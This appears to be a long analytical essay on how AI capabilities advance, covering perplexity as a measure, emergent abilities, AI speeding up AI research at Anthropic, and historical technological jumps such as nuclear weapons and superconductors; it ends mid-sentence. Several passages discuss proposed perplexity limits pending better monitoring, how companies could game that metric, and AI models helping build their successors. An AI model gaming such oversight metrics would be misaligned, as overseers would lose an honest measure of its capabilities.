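On average, model A is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens, and model B as if it were choosing between about two. Nearly all of the difference comes from tokens that are hard to guess. Both models can predict the "in" within a loop statement, but model B is better at predicting that the programmer is about to write a loop.

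OpenAI calculates its figures on the part of its internal code that it keeps out of training. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, as in the formula above.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki says the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Make good use of a chain of thought |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Work in cybersecurity and mathematics that Pachocki calls transformative |
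| An upgraded model, not named | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the important results began only with the last of these.

Small differences in loss accumulate over a long text. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is 0.15 per token, so over 100 tokens the probability of the exact text rises by a factor of e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. The drop may also be a large share of the loss that can be avoided. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict, for example, every name a programmer will choose, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the floor were 0.6, OpenAI would have removed almost half of the avoidable loss since GPT-4, compared with about a quarter if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to correspond to larger gains in ability as models approach the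 floor.

On this account, pretraining creates abilities, and prompting or reinforcement learning then draws them out. That fits Yue and colleagues' evidence that reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable. But perplexity doesn't predict which abilities will appear. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known what a model would do at 0.91 or 0.76. Abilities were matched to perplexity levels in hindsight, and Mowshowitz notes that the match doesn't show that lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics, since nearly everything about these models was improving at the same time.

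### A flat curve, then a steep one

OpenAI's published curve hardly moved for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. It began to fall with GPT-5.3, dropped a long way by GPT-6.2, and was lower still for the next internal model. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model.

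Figures from a competitor support this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 study whose rule Chinchilla corrected, replied to Pachocki in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data but objected that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports his comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's index.

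| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with practically no change in text prediction. The gain was smaller across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140 with almost the same loss. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity does not capture the benefit of chain-of-thought reasoning.

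The comparison matters because Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on levels of perplexity that they won't pass until they can monitor their models better. Such a limit would have applied to GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning and that they could easily manipulate the measure. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) gives the absurd example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some tokens a probability of zero, but it could be as capable as you like.

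But the flat stretch doesn't prove that pretraining stopped improving. A company can use a better method to reach the same loss with a smaller and cheaper model, and the curve doesn't show this. With GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, which may explain some of the flatness. Suppose the old method divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950. A model with an average loss of 0.91 on the old tokens has a total loss of 910. An equally good model using the new tokens has the same total, but its average is 910 / 950, or 0.96. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement over GPT-4. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is more reliable evidence, because both came after the change.

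The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the steep part of the curve is an artefact, since OpenAI measures perplexity on code and has trained its recent models more heavily on code. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small. Ivanov's measurements partly address Ord's concern, at least for models that anyone can download. Ivanov used nine sets of text, including web pages and code from after the models' training, and the choice of text made little difference to the result.

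Ivanov also estimated how much progress is not reflected in perplexity, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A model's perplexity and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (95% interval, 35% to 75%) did not come from better text prediction.

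Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, Pachocki and Kaplan are each right about roughly half of recent progress. Post-training accounted for most of OpenAI's gains up to o3, but pretraining contributed much more in 2026 than it had before.

### When the scoring rule makes an ability look sudden

Well before these models, researchers were arguing about whether abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On three-digit addition, for example, accuracy stayed close to zero as models grew and then climbed steeply.

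Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often produces the steep climb. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

Suppose five models multiply large numbers, and each is 10 percentage points more likely than the last to get a single digit of the answer right. If the correct answer has ten digits and errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power.

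| Model | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 69% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 79% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 89% | 31% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% |

The share of correct digits rises steadily from model to model, but the share of fully correct answers barely rises at first and then jumps from 31% to 90%, although the last model improved no more per digit than the others did. On a test of only 100 questions, model 1 would probably get no answers right, and a researcher might conclude that it can't multiply.

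Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they gave the GPT-3 family partial credit for arithmetic answers, the sudden improvement became gradual, and with more test questions even the small models did better than chance. Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation but thought it incomplete, because some abilities appeared suddenly even on tasks where the model only has to choose a category.

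Therefore, if a finer measure of the same work rises steadily, the sudden appearance of an ability is a product of the scoring rule. To show this for OpenAI's mathematical results, someone would need to know how close the earlier models came, for instance how many steps of a proof they got right before the first serious mistake. Pachocki gives no such figures. The results could have come from a gradual improvement in reliability, which would suddenly produce many finished proofs once most steps were sound, or from something the earlier models couldn't do at all.

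The strict rule is the one that matters here, because a failed proof doesn't solve the problem, even if mathematicians can learn from it. A smooth underlying curve would make the burst of results easier to foresee but no less important. It would also explain why people who followed perplexity closely could expect some new ability and still be surprised by which one appeared.

### Larger training runs or better ideas

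Pachocki attributes the steep fall in perplexity in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without saying how much each contributed. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and outsiders have usually guessed too high. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had guessed about 10²⁷ for Mythos Preview, but Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so we can't tell from it whether that guess was wrong.

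If outside estimates are generally too high, studies that depend on them may overstate how much compute contributes to performance. Mertens and colleagues, who attributed 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, may have overstated its contribution for some models, although their data end in March 2025. Kaplan's claim is also consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, because they measured only the loss on ordinary text, while Kaplan is writing about capabilities in general.

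Training compute is also only part of the compute a company uses. Before a large training run, researchers test many ideas on smaller models, and the compute figure for the finished model leaves out most of those experiments. A model whose final training run used fairly little compute can therefore depend on much more. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

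None of this shows whether Mythos Preview or GPT-6.2 rests on one large idea or dozens of small ones. Amodei's account of many compute multipliers makes many small ideas more likely, but the companies have published too little for outsiders to check.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

AI systems may also be improving their successors, which would speed up progress without any single new idea. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough investigation of this so far. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal data on training, computing and unreleased models. It also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, according to its description quoted by Mowshowitz.

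METR's best guess is that the pace of progress has roughly doubled since October 2025, with AI responsible for around 80% of the speed-up a year later, but it would not be surprised by a true speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, which agrees with Anthropic's statement that people made the advances behind Mythos Preview with little help from AI.

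METR and Anthropic's researchers had access to the evidence that Anthropic redacted but were very uncertain how to interpret it, so the 80% is an informed judgment rather than a measurement.

Most of the help was with research that people directed. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did at least large parts of the work in more than 90% of cases, but none of it fully autonomously.

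Doubling the pace of progress takes a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. A model's capability depends on both its training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
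2. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work, so the work has to increase by the square of two to three, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace after several months, the increase has to be larger still, perhaps 10 times.

Cotra notes that this is close to the speed-up Anthropic's employees reported for themselves in informal polls, about 12 times with the best internal model. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and employees can work faster without the company as a whole speeding up. The polls therefore add little support to Cotra's figure, which depends on rough assumptions.

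Measuring productivity from output is hard too. In a July note, METR analysed the amount of code that Anthropic's researchers produced and estimated a speed-up of more than a factor of 2 under several assumptions. It warned that AI may use more code for the same function, and that researchers may use AI to write programs they would not have bothered to write before, worth 5% to 20% as much as their normal code. As in Cotra's calculation, a speed-up of this size for researchers is compatible with Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview that the gain in overall progress was "well short of" a factor of 2.

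The most direct challenge to the 80% figure concerns computing for experiments. METR is confident that training compute did not grow unusually fast, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in the compute used for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

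With research compute fixed, labour would have to increase 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If research compute also doubled, labour would only have to double and would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more compute as its researchers became more productive, and estimates that AI's share then falls below half. But if the company bought that compute because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI is indirectly responsible for some of the compute's effect, so the two causes are hard to separate even in principle.

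This matters for Anthropic's rules, which set a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks the company has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The other leading companies describe a smaller or less certain effect. Pachocki credits automation with only a minor part of OpenAI's improvement in 2026, though he says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed one model's unusually high score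 to more compute and investment. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer models, or using a looser standard than the October report. AI was already writing most of Google DeepMind's production code in October, but that may not have made progress much faster, because writing code faster saves little time if researchers spend most of theirs waiting for experiments.

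## Abrupt jumps in older technologies and the theories that explain them

The data on modern AI cover little more than a decade, and for the newest models only the companies that built them know what produced the gains. Older technologies have longer records, and we know what came afterwards. AI Impacts searched these records for sudden jumps, partly to judge how likely such a jump was in AI.

### How the survey found its cases

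AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have moved abruptly. These came from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, people responding to a cash reward, and Google Images searches for steep graphs. By 2020 the researchers had examined 38 trends (one of their summaries says 37) in about 21 areas.

To extrapolate a trend, a researcher judged whether the data up to a given point were closer to a straight line or an exponential curve. The earlier pace was the average rate of progress between the first and last points of that stretch. The researcher repeated this for each new record, and could start a new trend once the data had clearly left the old one. The results therefore depend heavily on judgment. Ten of the trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten contained jumps of at least ten years. The 20 trends with a consistent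 shape were about half as likely to contain one.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists ten events that clearly put some measure at least a century ahead of its trend.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
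| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
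| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Another five events caused clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 were at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess, but the earlier data were too noisy, short or irregular for that to be very surprising.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. This is weak evidence about technology in general, because people had suggested these trends for looking abrupt. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

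In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 12 had made a big jump and guessed that about four of those, or 8% of the technologies, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. Sempere alone made these judgments, quickly and without measuring anything, but they can be partly checked against AI Impacts' own studies of eight of the technologies. AI Impacts found jumps in three, all large and clear, while Sempere had rated seven as at least possibly big. The guess that about a third of the big jumps would pass the stricter test is therefore reasonable, though eight cases are too few to establish it.

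### Flight across the Atlantic

For about eighty years, passenger liners crossed the Atlantic a little faster with each new record. Then in June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts calculates that their flight was 351 years ahead of the trend.

Aircraft had become fast gradually. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been six years ahead of the ships, too small a lead for the survey to count. But early planes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required about 1,600 miles. Designers improved both speed and range over the next sixteen years, but the extra speed did not affect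 the transatlantic record until planes had enough range to cross. The record then jumped because it reflected all the speed gained since 1903.

The intercontinental missile is an even clearer example, because the distance itself sets a minimum speed. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight and follows the path of a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the lowest launch speed that covers a distance R gives a speed over the ground of

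u = √(gR / 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this is about 6,900 knots. The fastest crossing by plane in AI Impacts' data before 1957 was 288 knots, so a missile only slightly faster than a plane would have fallen into the sea. Rockets had been getting faster for years, but they could enter this particular contest only with a jump of centuries. Grace points out that someone comparing the two trends could have predicted it.

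### Nuclear weapons

Engineers compare explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match the effect of one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from roughly 0.5 to 2, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, a rise of about eleven more doublings, which would have taken around 5,600 years at the old pace. Using more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at that pace.

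The most obvious cause is that fission releases nuclear energy, which is typically about a hundred thousand times greater for the same mass than the chemical energy that earlier explosives released. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, notes that almost no energy sources fall between the two. The best chemical fuel in her table, hydrogen, stores 142 megajoules per kilogram, and the weakest nuclear source, tritium, stores more than 580,000.

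That can't be the whole explanation, because people may use a new technology's advantage badly at first. The first jet-propelled cars to break the land speed record, for example, broke it only narrowly. Grace suggests that nuclear weapons could not start with such a small improvement because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, below which there is no nuclear explosion.

A commenter on the essay disputed this, arguing that nuclear weapons can be very weak. The American Davy Crockett had the power of only about 10 tons of TNT. A reply pointed out that the Davy Crockett was also small, so its power per kilogram was closer to that of other nuclear weapons. The commenter's point weakens the argument from critical mass, but the gap between chemical and nuclear energy is enough to explain most of the jump.

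The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The money probably affected when the jump happened more than how large it was. Grace argues that if governments had known about fission for centuries and spent a little on it each year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then powerful ones.

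Nuclear weapons may not have brought an abrupt jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that each extra bomb of an early type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 including a share of the development costs. TNT itself cost about $10,500 per ton. That figure understates the cost of a conventional bomb, since it leaves out the casing and other parts, but the comparison gives no sign of a large saving. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress is generally smoother on measures people care a great deal about, because they will already have looked hard for small improvements.

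The rest of the survey fits this idea fairly well. AI Impacts separated measures of a product's overall performance from measures of single features, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six trends in product performance averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps exceeded a century of progress. But explosive power per kilogram was a major feature in 1945, because it allowed one aircraft to destroy a city.

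### Superconductors

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The first one, discovered in 1911, was mercury, which superconducts below 4.2 kelvin (K), or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Over the next 75 years, physicists found materials that worked at higher temperatures, raising the record by an average of 0.41 K a year. The accepted theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30 K.

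In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a superconductor that worked at 35 K. It was a ceramic containing copper and oxygen, while researchers had mostly studied metal alloys. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) puts this 26 years ahead of the trend, and Grace judges that the earlier data were too uneven for the jump to be clear. The following year other researchers found a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, that worked at 93 K:

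(93 − 35) / 0.41 ≈ 141 years of progress

141 − 1 year elapsed = 140 years

The smaller jump was therefore the more surprising one. Bednorz and Müller had contradicted a theory and opened up a new class of materials, and they won the Nobel Prize in 1987. Once other physicists knew where to look, they took only a year to set a much higher record. The record continued to rise by 5.7 K a year, about 14 times the earlier pace.

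Grace noticed this combination of a jump and a steeper slope in many of the trends. Fifteen of the 38 changed pace sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The method may account for part of the pattern, because when a trend becomes steeper, the first points on the new slope look like jumps if the researcher still expects the old pace.

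### A giant ship and a wonder drug

The SS *Great Eastern*, designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel and launched in 1858, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship. *Historic trends in ship size* (AI Impacts, 2019) finds that it was 416 years ahead of the trend, if ship size was growing exponentially. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so it used the largest Royal Navy battleships as a substitute. This seems fair, since three years before the *Great Eastern* was launched, the world's largest ship was only slightly bigger than the largest battleship.

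But the battleships fit another curve at least as well. If T is a ship's tonnage, a measure of its capacity, then

T = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants estimated from the data. This is a hyperbola, which grows faster and faster and becomes infinite at a finite date, here about 1869. Measured against it, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early.

The small figure is a weaker objection than it seems. If the curve predicts an infinitely large ship in 1869, no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years early, however large it was. Nobody built a longer ship than the *Great Eastern* until 1899, which supports the view that it was exceptional. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere used that gap to measure the jump and got about 40 years. Depending on the method, the ship was 11, about 40 or more than 400 years ahead of its time.

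It was also a commercial failure. Brunel had designed it for voyages to the Far East, but that route had too little traffic, and it couldn't compete with the ships already in service on the Atlantic. Its holds never filled, and the owners sold it in 1864 after years of losses. It then laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable, which was much more useful and is also on Grace's list.

Penicillin, by contrast, was an important invention that produced no measured jump. AI Impacts examined its effect on syphilis, for which it quickly became the preferred treatment. Syphilis deaths in the United States fell rapidly, but the fastest drop came in about 1940, before doctors could prescribe penicillin. Even that drop was equal to only five years of earlier progress. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, with no sudden drop in any single year.

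Penicillin was also not clearly more likely than the older drugs to cure a patient who finished treatment. The older drugs, based on arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90% of such patients, while an early figure for penicillin was 85%. But the old treatment took about a year and could be poisonous, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it. Penicillin took about eight days. If these figures are right, the older drugs cured about 23 of every 100 people who started treatment, compared with about 85 for penicillin.

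AI Impacts' *Penicillin and syphilis* suggests that, counted this way, penicillin might be worth at least thirty years of progress, but there aren't enough data to check. The trend before penicillin was unusually steep, because Salvarsan, an arsenic drug introduced in 1910, had replaced mercury, which killed many patients and may not have helped the others. Syphilis is also only one of the diseases penicillin treats. We can conclude only that AI Impacts found no jump where it looked, which is also roughly its result for AlexNet.

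A commenter on Sempere's post thought the exercise had little value, because with enough hindsight and enough measures a researcher can make almost anything look continuous. The commenter would ask instead whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it. Sempere replied with the example of radar, which improved in several steps during the Second World War but fast enough to make German submarines much less effective. Sempere had counted it as a big jump for that reason.

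### What surrounds a major invention

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the survey, later wrote *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), in which he thinks the first version of a major invention is almost always of little practical value. The first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within weeks. At that speed, a 1,400-word message would take more than nine days, about as long as sending it by ship.

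The cable still counts as a jump of 2,085 years because AI Impacts measured the time to send a 140-character message. A poor first version can be a huge jump on a measure of the one thing it does well. Designers often deliberately give up other abilities to improve one. Alcock and Brown's bomber, for example, needed range above all, so it could do without the ability to carry bombs.

Progress tends to speed up after a poor start. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than fifteen years after the invention of the laser in 1960. Korzekwa suggests that a first version leaves many easy improvements for others to find. Computer hardware is an exception, since it kept improving at a fairly steady pace even when the underlying technology changed.

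The years before a major invention are often busy too. While steamships were cutting the crossing time to a quarter, the telegraph and the aeroplane both crossed the Atlantic for the first time. Korzekwa finds this pattern less striking, because technological progress in general was speeding up when most of these inventions appeared.

Experts also tend to disagree until somebody succeeds. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work, and some Manhattan Project scientists thought the bomb would fail completely. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted it was suitable only for infections on the surface of the body. Korzekwa attributes much of a ten-year delay in developing the drug to such doubts and misunderstandings.

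Korzekwa puts the chance that at least one of these patterns is mostly wrong at about 50%. Most of the examples came from the same pool of suggested jumps, so inventions that arrived without a clear first version are probably underrepresented. Nuclear weapons are a clear exception to the pattern of first versions performing poorly. Korzekwa attributes this to wartime secrecy, urgency and a shortage of material, which forced the scientists to solve the practical problems before their first test.

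### Long calm periods and sudden breaks

The best-known theory of such jumps comes from research on business. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied the cement, airline and minicomputer industries from their beginnings to 1980. *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* (1986) describes long periods of small improvements broken by occasional breakthroughs. Like Henderson and Clark, Tushman and Anderson look at how breakthroughs affect the knowledge a company already has. Established companies usually introduce the breakthroughs that build on this knowledge, while newcomers usually introduce those that make it worthless.

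In their later paper, *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design*, Anderson and Tushman expect a breakthrough to start a period of rival designs, which ends when one of them, but not the original version of the breakthrough, becomes the standard. They also expect most of a technology's total improvement to come before the period of small refinements begins.

Superconductors fit the theories very well. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by less than 26 K in 75 years, then by about 90 K in the two years after Bednorz and Müller's discovery, and the first ceramic was not the most important one. Transatlantic flight fits the theories' claims about companies, because knowing how to build a fast ocean liner is little help in building a plane.

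The *Great Eastern* does not fit the theory well, because it was a large jump that did not set off a contest to build something bigger. The theory also predicts a quiet period before each break, but Korzekwa found that progress was often already speeding up. The two may be compatible if the earlier acceleration came from a rival technology, as it did with steamships and planes. More seriously, the theory describes the sequence of events but does not explain the timing of the breaks.

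### An old technology in a new place

Daniel Levinthal, an expert on business strategy, argues in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998) that the decisive event in an abrupt jump is usually the use of an existing technology for a new purpose, with little change to the technology itself. He compares this to how a new species can form when some animals reach a new habitat. The new use has different requirements and may attract far more money, so the technology develops quickly in a new direction. It may then spread to other uses and replace the technologies people used before.

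Levinthal's main example is wireless communication. Heinrich Hertz built equipment to produce and detect radio waves in laboratory experiments. Others adapted it to send telegraph messages, and wireless telephones followed much later. At each stage, the change of purpose was larger than the immediate change in the equipment.

This predicts large effects from small technical changes, and a burst of development after the move. Transatlantic flight fits the first prediction well. Alcock and Brown's plane was a modified bomber, and its gain in speed over other planes explains almost none of the jump. Funk's *Technological Change within Nested Hierarchies* traces jumps in information technology to gradual improvements in components, which helps explain their timing. For flight, better engines and larger fuel loads would eventually have made a crossing possible, whoever attempted it first.

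Penicillin is a partial match. Its great success came when Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it as an injection, a use that Fleming had ruled out, but they also had to learn to purify it, which was a substantial technical change. Nuclear weapons and superconductors do not fit, because in 1939 nobody had an established fission technology to move to a new use, and YBa₂Cu₃O₇ set its record in the same field of research as the materials before it.

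### New combinations

In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argues that every technology combines earlier ones and makes use of some natural effect. A jet engine, for example, combines a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, each with its own history. New technologies become parts for later ones, so the number of possible combinations grows. Occasionally scientists discover a new effect, which makes a family of technologies possible.

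If this is right, an invention's parts should be older than the invention, and several people should attempt it at about the same time, once the parts are good enough. The transatlantic telegraph combined a technology that already worked on land with a long insulated cable and ships to lay it. Several crews were preparing to fly the Atlantic in 1919, although the end of the war and a newspaper's cash prize also explain the timing.

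Arthur's emphasis on natural effects fits nuclear weapons better than the other two theories do. The bomb used many existing industrial methods, but its jump came from fission. Ralph Gomory, then IBM's director of research, made a related point in 1983. He thought breakthroughs were fairly rare and often came from new knowledge in a quite different area, and that series of small steps produced significant advances just as often.

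Recombination applies to nearly every invention. The *Great Eastern* combined an iron hull, sails, paddle wheels and a propeller, but ordinary steamships were combinations too. Arthur's theory helps explain why an invention became possible, but it gives no way to calculate whether that invention will be six years ahead of the trend or four hundred.

### The agent loop

Levinthal's account fits the agent loop best. Developers took a model that predicted text and used it to choose actions on a computer. A chat answer only had to satisfy a reader, but in a loop the command had to run and the tests had to pass. The new use later attracted a great deal of money, and companies began to train their models for it.

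The comparison is weaker on timing. In the spring of 2023 the new use attracted tens of thousands of programmers but produced little useful work. Funk's emphasis on components and the example of flight help explain the delay, because models had to become reliable enough before their other abilities were of much use on a long task. Reliability limited models much as range limits a plane, but tasks come in all lengths, whereas an ocean has a fixed width. Each improvement in reliability therefore made somewhat longer tasks possible, and METR's time horizons rose without a single enormous jump.

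Arthur's theory explains why several groups built similar systems within ten months, since all had access to language models and to tools that a program could control. Tushman and Anderson's theory is harder to apply. AutoGPT and BabyAGI were rival designs of the kind it predicts, and both lost most of their users. But the simple loop that programmers eventually adopted was close to ReAct, which came before both.

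## How science recognises important work

It is often impossible to date a scientific discovery. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn explained why in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. To discover something unexpected, scientists have to notice that it exists and understand what it is, which can take years.

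### The discovery of oxygen

Kuhn's main example is oxygen. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated red mercury oxide, collected the gas it gave off and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he decided it was ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual, phlogiston being a substance that chemists thought burning materials released. Antoine Lavoisier also thought at first that the gas was ordinary air, only purer. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a separate gas and one of the two main constituents of air, but Priestley never accepted this.

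Priestley collected oxygen in 1774, but his sample was impure, and if an impure sample counts as a discovery, then everyone who had ever bottled air had also discovered oxygen. If discovery instead requires a correct understanding of the gas, Lavoisier does not qualify either, because he thought it contained caloric, the supposed matter of heat, an idea chemists did not give up until the 1860s. Kuhn places the discovery between 1774 and about 1777 and considers any more exact date arbitrary.

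A standard test had misled both men. Chemists judged the quality of air by mixing two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measuring what was left. Common air left one volume, and they expected any other gas to leave more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so the test did not distinguish it from common air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. AI benchmarks can have the same weakness. Perplexity, for instance, hardly distinguishes GPT-4o from the far more capable o3.

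Scientists had similar trouble recognising nuclear fission. After almost five years of research on the reaction, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had chemical evidence that uranium was turning into barium, a much lighter element. They wrote that as chemists they should accept this, but as "nuclear chemists" they could not yet, because it contradicted all previous experience.

Kuhn makes an exception for discoveries that scientists expect, such as new elements that fill gaps in the periodic table. *Scientific Discovery* (Schindler, 2015) calls these "what-that" discoveries, because the idea comes before the observation, and calls surprises like oxygen "that-what" discoveries. The agent loop was closer to an expected discovery, since programmers described in early 2023 what a model in a loop might do, before any model did it well. Chain of thought was closer to a surprise, because users noticed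 that it helped before researchers studied why.

### Papers that become popular late

Citations offer a rough way to compare many discoveries at once. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) examined 22 million papers from more than a century for sleeping beauties, which are papers that get little attention for years and then suddenly become popular. Earlier studies had found few of them, but had used arbitrary cut-offs for the length of the delay and the number of citations.

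Ke and colleagues replaced the cut-offs with a "beauty coefficient", B. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. If ℓₜ is the height of the line t years after publication and cₜ is the actual number of citations that year, then

B = sum of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), from publication to the best year

Suppose a paper gets no citations until its peak year, ten years after publication, when it gets 20. A straight line from publication to the peak rises by 2 a year, so the paper falls short of it by 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18. These shortfalls add up to a B of 90. If the 20 citations came after twenty years instead, B would be 190. A paper whose citations rise steadily to their peak has a B of zero.

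Five of the 15 highest scores in the study belong to these papers:

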